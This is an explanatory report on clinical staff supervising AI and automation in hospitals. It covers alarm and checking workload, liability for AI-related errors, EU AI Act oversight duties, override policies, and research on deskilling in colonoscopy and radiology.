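At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Limbic, the company that makes the chatbot. The results may still be right, but the study's design could have made them too favourable in several ways. Everyone who took part knew which assessments had involved AI, and answered the questions about those first. Patients who refer themselves through a chatbot may also be easier to assess than those referred by a doctor. The study measured wellbeing as how energetic, confident or anxious people felt about the assessments, using a scale the researchers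 wrote themselves, so it provides little evidence about burnout.

The study also compared a full report with a brief referral note, so an ordinary online form with the same questionnaires might have helped nearly as much. It didn't check whether the practitioners' assessments were accurate, so feeling less uncertain isn't necessarily a good sign.

The job demands-resources model, which Guo and colleagues used, helps explain why these practitioners might benefit when an intensive care nurse does not. Demands are the parts of a job that use up energy, such as time pressure or constant alertness, and too many of them lead to exhaustion. Resources are the parts that help people do the job and make it feel worthwhile, such as useful information, support from colleagues and control over their own work. A new system can add demands, resources or both.

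The talking therapy practitioners carried out about eight assessments a week on average. When a report was available, it gave them information they would otherwise have had to gather themselves, and they could read it before the appointment. An intensive care nurse may get about eight alarms in an hour, often with no new information, and can't choose when to deal with them. A radiologist's situation falls between these two. AI may feel like a resource if she can open its findings when she wants a second look, but like a demand if she has to explain every disagreement in writing. Parikh and Lexa report that some radiologists now write such explanations in response to false findings.

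Resources don't necessarily offset demands. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, physicians who found AI useful felt more fulfilled, but finding it useful didn't seem to weaken the link between perceived risk and burnout. A useful product could therefore leave a physician both fulfilled and burned out.

The gains and the extra work may also go to different people. With a deterioration score, the doctor on call may hear about sick patients sooner, while the nurse takes more observations, answers the false alerts and records why she didn't act on them. A survey that averaged their responses might find no change in wellbeing. Before a launch, the manager should list what the system will add to each person's shift and what it will take away, and be wary if it only adds work for anyone.

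### Finding ninety minutes

The burden of checking is easy to overlook because each check is short. If a nurse had to check 120 outputs in a 12-hour shift and each took 45 seconds, she would spend 90 minutes checking, an eighth of the shift. If she also needed 15 seconds after each interruption to remember what she was doing, the total would be two hours.

A nurse needs 90 minutes to check all 120 outputs properly. The system may save her that much time on other tasks, in which case she loses no time overall, or the hospital may provide more staff or give her fewer patients. Otherwise, she will have to choose between talking to patients less, skipping a break, staying late and checking less carefully. If she has only 30 minutes, she could give each output 15 seconds or check 40 of them properly. Either way, the hospital would still claim in its safety plan that a nurse checks them all.

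A better product doesn't shorten the work. The table assumes that she still checks all 120 outputs and catches every error.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs | Checking time for each error found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 per shift | 15 minutes |
| 1% | About 1 per shift | 75 minutes |
| 0.1% | About 1 in eight shifts | 12.5 hours |

If 5% of outputs contain errors, the nurse finds them often enough to see why she is checking. At 0.1%, she checks about a thousand outputs to find one error, and has the same problem as the anaesthetist whose device hardly ever fails. The hospital should then ask whether checking every output is still a good use of a nurse's time. It may be for some errors, such as a wrong dose that could kill someone, but for many others a different safeguard would probably work better.

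### Ways to cut the load

Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms, the number of checks or the strain of checking. These options differ mainly in their risks.

| Change | What it might achieve | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix sensors and leads | Fewer alarms about equipment | Little, apart from the staff time |
| Adjust limits for each patient | Fewer alarms that need no action | Limits too wide to catch a real change |
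| Add a short delay | Brief alarms stop before they sound | A later warning when the problem is real |
| Filter alarms with software | Far fewer false alarms | The filter may remove true ones |
| Check a selection of outputs | Less checking time | Errors among the rest go through |
| Rotate the watching | Shorter spells of vigilance | More handovers, and the cost of staff |

Equipment is the obvious place to start reducing alarms. In the gynaecological surgical unit, loose leads and detached oxygen probes caused 2,892 of the 6,571 alarms (44%). Better electrodes and more careful placement could prevent some of these without making staff less likely to hear an alarm for a sick patient.

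On the same unit, staff had changed the preset limit for only 35 of the 1,873 alarms about patients. Presets can themselves cause excess alarms. The monitors in San Francisco came from the factory set to show a silent message for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, but the hospital had changed it to a beep. Drew and colleagues found that patients who had the condition all the time were a major source of excess alarms, and recommended an alarm only when it starts or stops. Hospitals with noisy monitors should check which settings they chose themselves before blaming the supplier.

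A short delay before an alarm sounds would prevent the many alarms that end before anyone can respond. Over a quarter of alarms in the gynaecological unit were momentary. Drew and colleagues want staff to be able to set delays for some kinds of alarm. The right delay depends on how quickly the patient could come to harm, so one that is harmless for a brief dip in oxygen would be unacceptable for a stopped heart.

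Software can also filter out false alarms, and *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* presents an algorithm to recognise them. If a filter removed 80% of the false rhythm alarms in San Francisco and 1% of the true ones, the number of alarms would fall from 12,671 to about 3,650, and the share that were true would rise from 11% to 38%. But the filter would also remove 14 true alarms in a month without anyone on the unit knowing. Most of them might not have needed treatment, but the hospital would have to assign someone the extra work of checking what the filter had removed.

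Checking only some outputs saves the most time but needs the most thought. If 30 of the nurse's 120 outputs could lead to serious harm, she might check all of those and a random tenth of the other 90. That takes 29 minutes instead of 90. If the product makes six errors a shift, spread evenly across the outputs, about four will go unchecked. That is reasonable only if those errors are minor or somebody will catch them later, so the hospital should sort outputs by potential harm before sorting them by error rate.

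Rotation is for cases in which somebody has to watch. Two people who swap every half hour would stay within the limit Bainbridge cited, though each swap needs a proper handover. Many departments couldn't spare the second person, and for them it may be better to use the device for fewer patients.

Hospitals can also remove a system. Parikh and Lexa praise leaders who have the courage to drop AI that isn't adding value, which is hard once a hospital has paid for it and trained everyone. Planning ahead is easier. Before the deterioration score goes live on Ward 6, the manager could count the alarms and checks the ward already has in an ordinary week. If the supplier expects the score to add 20 alerts a day, she and the nurses can then decide which existing alarms and checks to stop.

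## Responsibility, blame and the freedom to override

Once a hospital has decided which outputs staff must check, it has to decide who is responsible for the ones that go wrong. If a nurse accepts a low deterioration score for a patient who looks ill, and the patient dies, an investigator will ask why she ignored what she could see. If she dismisses a high score because a patient looks well, and he collapses an hour later, the investigator will ask why she ignored the warning. In both cases, the electronic record will show which score she saw and when.

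Incorrect AI output may help cause a radiologist's mistake. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, found that radiologists' false negative rate was 2.7% without AI, but between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI result wrongly showed nothing abnormal. Many radiologists already worry about being sued. Parikh and Lexa cite a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

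### Who should answer for an error

One argument is that clinicians get blamed because they are the easiest people to blame. A clinician makes the final decision and signs for it, but usually didn't choose the product and can't inspect how it works. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, explains that the law has traditionally held clinicians liable, and that opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on the UK and Ireland, described courts as seemingly reluctant to hold developers liable. A patient's lawyer may therefore have an easier case against the doctor, whose decision is in the notes, than against the supplier. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact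 of a crash.

One argument for giving a single professional the final responsibility is that it makes patients safer. The clinician can see the patient and has information that the product lacks. If she could pass the blame to the software, she would have less reason to read its drafts before signing them. Her responsibility also justifies her freedom to override the software. If the hospital were responsible for every output instead, it might reasonably tell its staff to follow them all.

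The reply is convincing for decisions the clinician controls. A nurse should answer for walking past a patient who looks grey. But it doesn't follow that she should answer for a score that uses an assumed normal breathing rate without showing it, or for missing an error when she had 30 minutes to do 90 minutes of checking. The supplier controls the software, and the hospital controls the purchase, the settings and the staffing, so each should answer for its own part.

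Clinicians disagree about how to divide responsibility. In a European survey cited by Parikh and Lexa, 41% of radiologists expected to carry the legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In the American Medical Association's survey, 85% of US physicians wanted either to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice or to be responsible for the decision.

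A nurse's employer usually pays any damages, but she may still lose her job or face action from her professional regulator. Whether she was at fault depends largely on what a reasonable colleague would have done. Several experiments have tested how people judge what is reasonable when AI is involved.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 people hypothetical malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants saw radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein warns that this could leave a radiologist worse off than missing the abnormality without AI.

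His team then tested whether jurors' judgments depended on how the radiologist worked with the AI. The 282 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed bleeding on a scan that the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two.

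Of the jurors, 75% sided against the radiologist who read the scan once and 53% against the one who read it twice. Penn State calls the first group almost 50% more likely to do so, but the difference is only about 40%. If the groups were of equal size, the true gap could be from about 11 to 33 percentage points. A second reading offers limited protection, since more than half of the jurors still found against the radiologist who did one. It may not help when the AI also misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

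Mock jurors were also less likely to hold the radiologist liable when they learned the AI's error rates. The experiments don't establish why, but people may assume a flag is nearly always right unless told otherwise. On the surgical ward described earlier, more than five in six alarms were false, and a juror who knew that could see why a careful nurse might dismiss one.

A hospital should keep dated copies of its product fact sheets and local validation results, since they show what staff knew when they made a decision. These records won't always help the clinician. If they show that 95% of a product's flags are right, they will make it harder to justify rejecting one.

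Hindsight makes it harder for a radiologist to defend overriding an AI. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse the expert who missed it. An AI marks the abnormality in advance, and some hospitals keep those marks permanently with the images, according to Parikh and Lexa. A lawyer could therefore show the court exactly what the radiologist rejected.

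Baird, one of Bernstein's colleagues, thinks radiologists now have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI. They can protect themselves by ordering another scan whenever the AI flags something, but patients then go through more tests and worry about the results.

### How people judge treatment decisions

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults to judge a doctor's decision about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor consulted an AI system, which recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor then accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how far a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

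Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts rather than juries. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

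| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

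Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that people thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. But a doctor who rejected standard advice also gave a non-standard dose, so this comparison mixes the effect of disagreeing with the AI with the effect of the dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. US adults in 2023 rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when it agreed with the AI, for either dose. German physicians rated it 0.76 points more reasonable for the non-standard dose, but their 0.24-point difference for the standard dose could be due to chance.

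Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal advantage of following AI would grow as its use became more common. In their experiment, agreeing with the AI added 1.22 points for either dose, but by 2023 the advantage among US adults had shrunk by about two-thirds. Americans may have become more sceptical of AI, but the two studies also recruited people through different companies, and Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their US participants, mostly under rules set in advance for unfinished surveys and failed attention checks.

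A doctor may face less blame overall if she rejects AI advice she believes is bad, because rejecting it may prevent harm. The participants judged cases in which harm had already happened, so their judgments don't account for the harm avoided. Suppose a doctor believes that following a recommendation would harm 20 patients in 100 and rejecting it would harm five. Even if jurors blamed her for half of the harms after she followed the advice and three-quarters after she rejected it, she could expect blame for ten patients if she followed it and about four if she rejected it.

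### Courts and insurers

Court judgments are still a poor check on these experiments. As Penn State explains, most malpractice claims settle out of public view, and the rest can take years. Lawsuits over older imaging technology were also slow to appear. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Berlin's figures for one US county, where the first lawsuit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT scanning and four years after MRI. A lack of rulings about a new AI product therefore doesn't prove that using it is legally safe.

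Before launching an AI or automation product, a hospital should ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether its policy covers harm involving the product. It should also ask whether the policy still applies if staff use the product for patients outside its intended use or consult a private chatbot, and whether staff must record why they rejected an output. Doctors who buy their own cover should ask the same questions, because the hospital's policy may not protect them.

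### Doctors who wait for the radiologist

A chest X-ray programme in Singapore shows how fear of blame can affect ordinary work. In January 2025, one public clinic introduced an AI tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, to read the films. If the AI found a film normal, the family doctor could look at it and send the patient home before a radiologist reported on it. Films it found abnormal went to a radiologist the same day. Doctors could override either route by asking for an early report on a "normal" film or by acting at once on an "abnormal" one.

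Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed ten doctors at a primary care clinic and held group discussions with ten more. Doctors who felt confident about reading X-rays found the AI useful because it let them treat patients sooner. Those who felt less confident preferred to wait for the radiologist. One feared that a decision based on her own reading and the AI's output might be wrong and have legal consequences.

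Waiting for the radiologist's report was often sensible. In local tests, 91.3% of the films that the AI called normal were normal. If the same rate applied to the 177 films it called normal over ten weeks in 2025, about 15 of them had an abnormality, though perhaps a minor one. A doctor who can't read the film well adds little protection against such errors. The wait was also usually short, at about an hour, or two to three hours on a busy day.

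The interviews measured how confident the doctors were, but not how competent they were. The clinic could test all its doctors on films with known answers to find out which of them can safely act sooner and which should wait.

Legal worries were milder than in much of the earlier research, which Kuang and colleagues attribute to radiologists still reporting on every film. If a radiologist later found something, the clinic could call the patient back. Doctors described this as a safety net for themselves and their patients. One thought it would be unfair to remove the radiologist and leave the family doctor with all the responsibility. Another said a widely accepted tool might help a doctor's legal defence, but one still being trialled would not.

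The doctors may have held back some criticism, because a physician interviewed them at work and one of the researchers ran the programme. The study didn't measure patients' outcomes. It suggests that if a hospital removes the second reader to save money, frightened doctors will look for another one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act gives organisations their own duties. It calls the supplier of a system the "provider" and the hospital using it the "deployer". In July 2026, an amending law known as the omnibus changed several of these duties and postponed others. The table shows the three that most directly affect supervision.

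| Article | Duty | Position since the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Suppliers and hospitals must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Applies now, in a weaker form |
| 14, human oversight | Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them | Applies to AI in medical devices from August 2028, but the Commission may limit it |
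| 26(2), assigning oversight | Hospitals must give oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Applies from the same date, and the Commission's new power doesn't cover it |

Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this strict duty didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) interprets the new duty as requiring organisations to document their training, but not to certify that each person is competent. A hospital might therefore comply by keeping an attendance register, even if its night staff still got most questions about a product's limits wrong.

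According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national authorities gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the rules that already apply, but national enforcement is possible only in countries that have set up an authority.

Article 26(2) is much closer to what a supervisor needs because it covers authority and support as well as training. The omnibus kept it but delayed it, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date it starts to apply to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A private hospital that installs a deterioration score in 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 26(2) for that product.

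The Commission can also limit some duties for medical devices and similar products where product safety law already gives equal protection. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 as the articles the Commission can limit. These include Article 14, on design, but not Article 26, so the hospital would still have to choose and support suitable people even if the Commission relaxed the supplier's duties.

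Not every clinical product counts as high-risk. A scribe that only drafts notes may not be a medical device, in which case Article 4 would apply but Articles 14 and 26 might not. A hospital that wants safe supervision should use Article 26(2) as its standard for all its AI products now, regardless of when it becomes legally binding.

### Professional guidance in the UK and the US

Professional regulators place more of the responsibility on the individual clinician. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards took a similar position in 2024. These positions leave judgment with clinicians but don't give them the time or authority to exercise it.

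In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance recommending that organisations train their staff, monitor AI products after introducing them and report safety problems confidentially.

### What a hospital should put in place

Researchers have tested very few of the measures that would protect both staff and patients.

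| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Written authority to override | Recommended. Only 38% in the survey of US nurses felt safe overriding AI |
| A named contact for doubts | Recommended. The Singapore interviews suggest that access to an expert reassures doctors |
| Time to check and to ask | Recommended |
| Reporting without punishment | Recommended |
| Support after an AI-related error | Recommended |
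| Limits on rating individuals | Recommended, and partly a matter of law in the EU |
| A reading before seeing the AI's output | Tested on mock jurors' opinions |
| Error rates shown to those judging a case | Tested on mock jurors' opinions |

The override policy should set different rules for requesting more care and for deciding against it. On Ward 6, it could state that any nurse may call the emergency team without permission, whatever the score, and that nobody will criticise a call made in good faith. Dismissing a high score is riskier, so the nurse should first look at the patient and record a reason. For a pump or ventilator, the policy should also name who may stop it and what must then replace it.

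Recording the reason for an override should be quick. The surgical ward in the earlier example had 98 false alarms for every 1,000 patients. Spending three minutes writing about each one would take almost five hours in total, but choosing a reason from a short list in ten seconds would take about 16 minutes. Staff could save longer notes for when they reject a serious warning and the patient's condition is unclear.

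Each shift needs one named person who knows the product and will answer the phone, and staff need time to call. Doctors in Singapore valued being able to discuss a patient's history with a radiologist, which they couldn't do with the AI. The policy should state what to do when nobody answers, because otherwise an unsure nurse will wait.

The contact also needs time to take calls. If ten nurses each have six doubtful outputs in a shift and each call takes five minutes, the contact will be on the phone for five hours. If a hospital adds this role to a busy ward sister's existing work, she won't have time to do it. If calls are that frequent, the manager should also ask whether the product isn't good enough or the training has failed.

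Staff should report near misses as well as harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to an outcome such as death or serious harm to health, so a dangerous output that a nurse catches in time does not count as one. Her report could still prevent a later death. It should record the output, the product's version, any missing data, and what she did. Staff should also report correct outputs that they rejected, because otherwise the hospital will learn only about the product's mistakes.

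The hospital can promise not to discipline people for honest mistakes, but the promise shouldn't cover falsified records or deliberate harm. The hospital also has to be truthful with staff about the law, because in some places a court can order it to hand over incident reports. A nurse who learns this only after writing a report is unlikely to write another.

**Support after an error.** A clinician who accepted a wrong output may feel guilty about the patient and foolish for trusting the software. Someone outside the investigation should contact her within a day, offer time away from the software or from work, and explain what will happen next. She should also hear the outcome of the investigation, including whether the supplier has corrected the fault.

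When a nurse has accepted an AI output that turned out to be wrong, investigators can guard against hindsight bias by giving the same case to ten of her colleagues without revealing how it ended. If six of them also accept the output, the hospital has a problem with the product, the training or the workload, and retraining one nurse won't solve it. If none of them accept it, she may need more practice, but she still deserves support.

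Override rates are a poor basis for ranking staff, since careful and careless clinicians can override equally often. The rates also vary by chance. Two equally skilled nurses who each reject 80% of alarms over the long run could easily reject 13 and 19 of their next 20. If nurses know that managers are counting, some will start overriding less often, whether or not the outputs are right.

EU law offers some protection. The AI Act classes systems for monitoring employees and evaluating their performance as high-risk, and the duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But the category depends on a system's intended purpose, so it may not cover a manager who copies override rates from a deterioration score into a spreadsheet. Under the Act's text, as published by Osborne Clarke, national laws and collective agreements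 can give workers stronger protection, so staff representatives could negotiate a clear limit before the launch.

The hospital will still need some individual results to know who can supervise safely. It could use scores from practice cases to decide who needs more training and who may act on outputs alone, but keep them out of appraisals and pay decisions. The manager of Ward 6 should put this in writing before anyone takes the test, and name the people who will see the scores.

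## Keeping skills and checking that supervision still works

Suppose everyone on Ward 6 passes the practice cases and the deterioration score goes live. Two years later, the ward could be supervising the score badly even though nobody has been careless. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and their replacements get no training, 36% of the staff will never have taken the course. Those who did may remember how the score worked two updates ago. Few people will still be looking for mistakes if the score hasn't made an obvious one for months.

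A period with no detected errors is less reassuring than it feels. If a reviewer checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, if a nurse had 120 outputs to check each shift, about one would be wrong.

Staff may also lose skills, which already worries most US physicians. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.

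### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. For a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures after the launch. The 19 doctors had each done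 more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

| | Before AI, unaided | After AI arrived, unaided | After AI arrived, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

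The study's table shows that doctors using AI found adenomas more often than unaided doctors did in the same months. They found them less often than unaided doctors had before AI was introduced, though this second difference could be due to chance. Cancers were too rare to compare, with six in the unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and eight in those after. The table therefore doesn't support the interpretation of an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, who took the study to indicate that AI still finds more cancers overall.

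Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in colonoscopy, because the unaided doctors in those trials may have lost some skill through using AI on other days. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, finds this hard to support without knowing whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI at all.

### Objections and replies

More of the patients seen after the AI was introduced were men, and more had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues point out that both differences should have raised the detection rate. But these patients were also slightly younger (a median age of 59, compared with 62 before), which should have lowered it. The analysis adjusted for sex and for whether patients were under 60, but Zhou thinks other differences between the groups probably remain.

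Workload changed even more. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose 74%, from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 after. Doctors inspect the bowel while withdrawing the camera, and a busy doctor may withdraw it faster. The most serious objection is probably that the study has no data on withdrawal times, so it can't show whether doctors had lost skill or were in a hurry.

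The fall was also uneven. The rate went from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, whose smaller fall could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that unusually good results may have returned to normal. All four centres used the same AI system, so another product might have a different effect.

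*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a further objection, that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the main detection rate, and the study was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.071). But the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not fall, so if the doctors were missing more growths, they were mostly the less dangerous ones.

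In a later letter to the journal with the same title as the original study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills staff need when the AI is absent or misleading. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish figures don't show an improvement in anything else.

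Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors using AI stop searching and wait for its markings. They cite an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less across the image and more often mistook normal bowel lining for a growth. They also note that the Polish detection rate excluded sessile serrated lesions, growths that are harder to see. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions. They describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

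### Later evidence from colonoscopy and lung scans

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which can be calculated without laboratory results. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed.

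This weakens the case for lasting deskilling but doesn't refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a true fall to about 23%. AI also made no clear difference to their detection while they were using it, and doctors who don't rely on a tool have little reason to lose skill because of it. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary.

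A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in that study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of colonoscopies without AI and 0.7% of those with it, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16), and that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors would hardly need AI to see them. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study didn't measure. Doctors could also have improved with ordinary experience over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

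The evidence from imaging fits a temporary effect. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to reread 980 chest scans that they had originally reported before they had AI. The radiologists had originally reported at least one lung nodule (a small spot that is occasionally cancer) in 37.8% of the scans. That share was 26.5% immediately after they stopped using AI and 43.2% after three months without it.

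The drop is large, and differences between patients can't explain it because the same scans were used each time. But nobody established which scans contained nodules, so some of the findings that disappeared may have been false positives. The final figure, after three months without AI, is also well above the original one. Three months without AI might restore a lost skill, but it's unlikely to make senior radiologists better than before. They may have become more willing to report tiny spots, since most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less.

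### Reports from a cancer service

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster. One dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the plans, used to produce three or four candidate plans by hand but now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to produce a plan without AI, they could still do it but took longer than before.

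This evidence is mostly self-reported, and the exercise was informal. It does suggest signs a manager might notice before any error occurs, such as fewer alternatives considered and quicker approvals.

### Trainees who never gain the skill

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* separates deskilling from "never-skilling", in which trainees don't develop a skill because AI spares them the effort. Monitoring can compare a consultant's results with an earlier standard, but a trainee who has always used AI doesn't have one. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), deskilling is also easier to treat in principle, because the hospital can bring back the practice that AI displaced. A trainee who never learned the skill may need to be taught from the beginning.

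Most of the experiments on LLMs concern learning rather than lost skills, and few involve clinicians. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which school pupils with unrestricted AI did better than other pupils on mathematics practice problems, but worse when they later had to work alone. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. In a trial at the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers completed a coding task with or without AI. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*. The task involved programming tools that were new to the engineers, so the lower scores don't show that they lost skills they already had.

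Results from colonoscopy trainees are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in later independent work than those trained conventionally, though it compared only six doctors. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps more often while they had AI (39.5% of colonoscopies, up from 31.9%), and did no worse after losing it than before they had it. They had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had learned the basics unaided. Learning the basics before using AI may be sensible for other skills too.

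### Which skills to keep

A hospital can't keep every skill in practice, and some may not be worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need to, because surgeons can now treat many of those complications without open surgery.

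His example is reassuring only because another technique replaced the lost skill. Until it did, patients still depended on surgeons who could operate the old way. A useful test is whether somebody would need the skill before help could arrive. A nurse needs to recognise a sick patient within minutes if the deterioration score fails at night, but a doctor whose scribe fails can type slowly or finish the note the next day.

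### Ways to keep skills alive

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told a reporter that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now" (Scientific American). The remedies in the table are therefore reasonable but unproven.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided work | van de Sande and colleagues recommend it. The Polish results suggest that it may not be enough | Patients lose any benefit of the AI on those days |
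| Reading before seeing the output | Tested for accuracy, with mixed results, but not for keeping skills | About a minute per case |
| Simulated failures | Bainbridge recommended simulators for operators. Research on airline pilots supports the need to practise | Staff time, and someone to write realistic cases |
| Downtime drills | The lung scan study suggests that performance may dip just after AI stops | Disruption, and extra staff during the drill |

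Scheduled unaided work, the obvious remedy for deskilling, may not be enough on its own. The Polish doctors did about 47% of the colonoscopies counted after the AI arrived without its help. If the fall in detection was deskilling, that much practice didn't prevent it. Perhaps practice helps only when people learn how they did, or the doctors tried less hard on days without AI. A hospital that schedules unaided work should therefore also give staff their results.

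Working without AI can also harm patients. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 100 than doctors using it. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors would have missed no more without AI. A hospital needs its own figures to know how many more adenomas its doctors would miss without AI.

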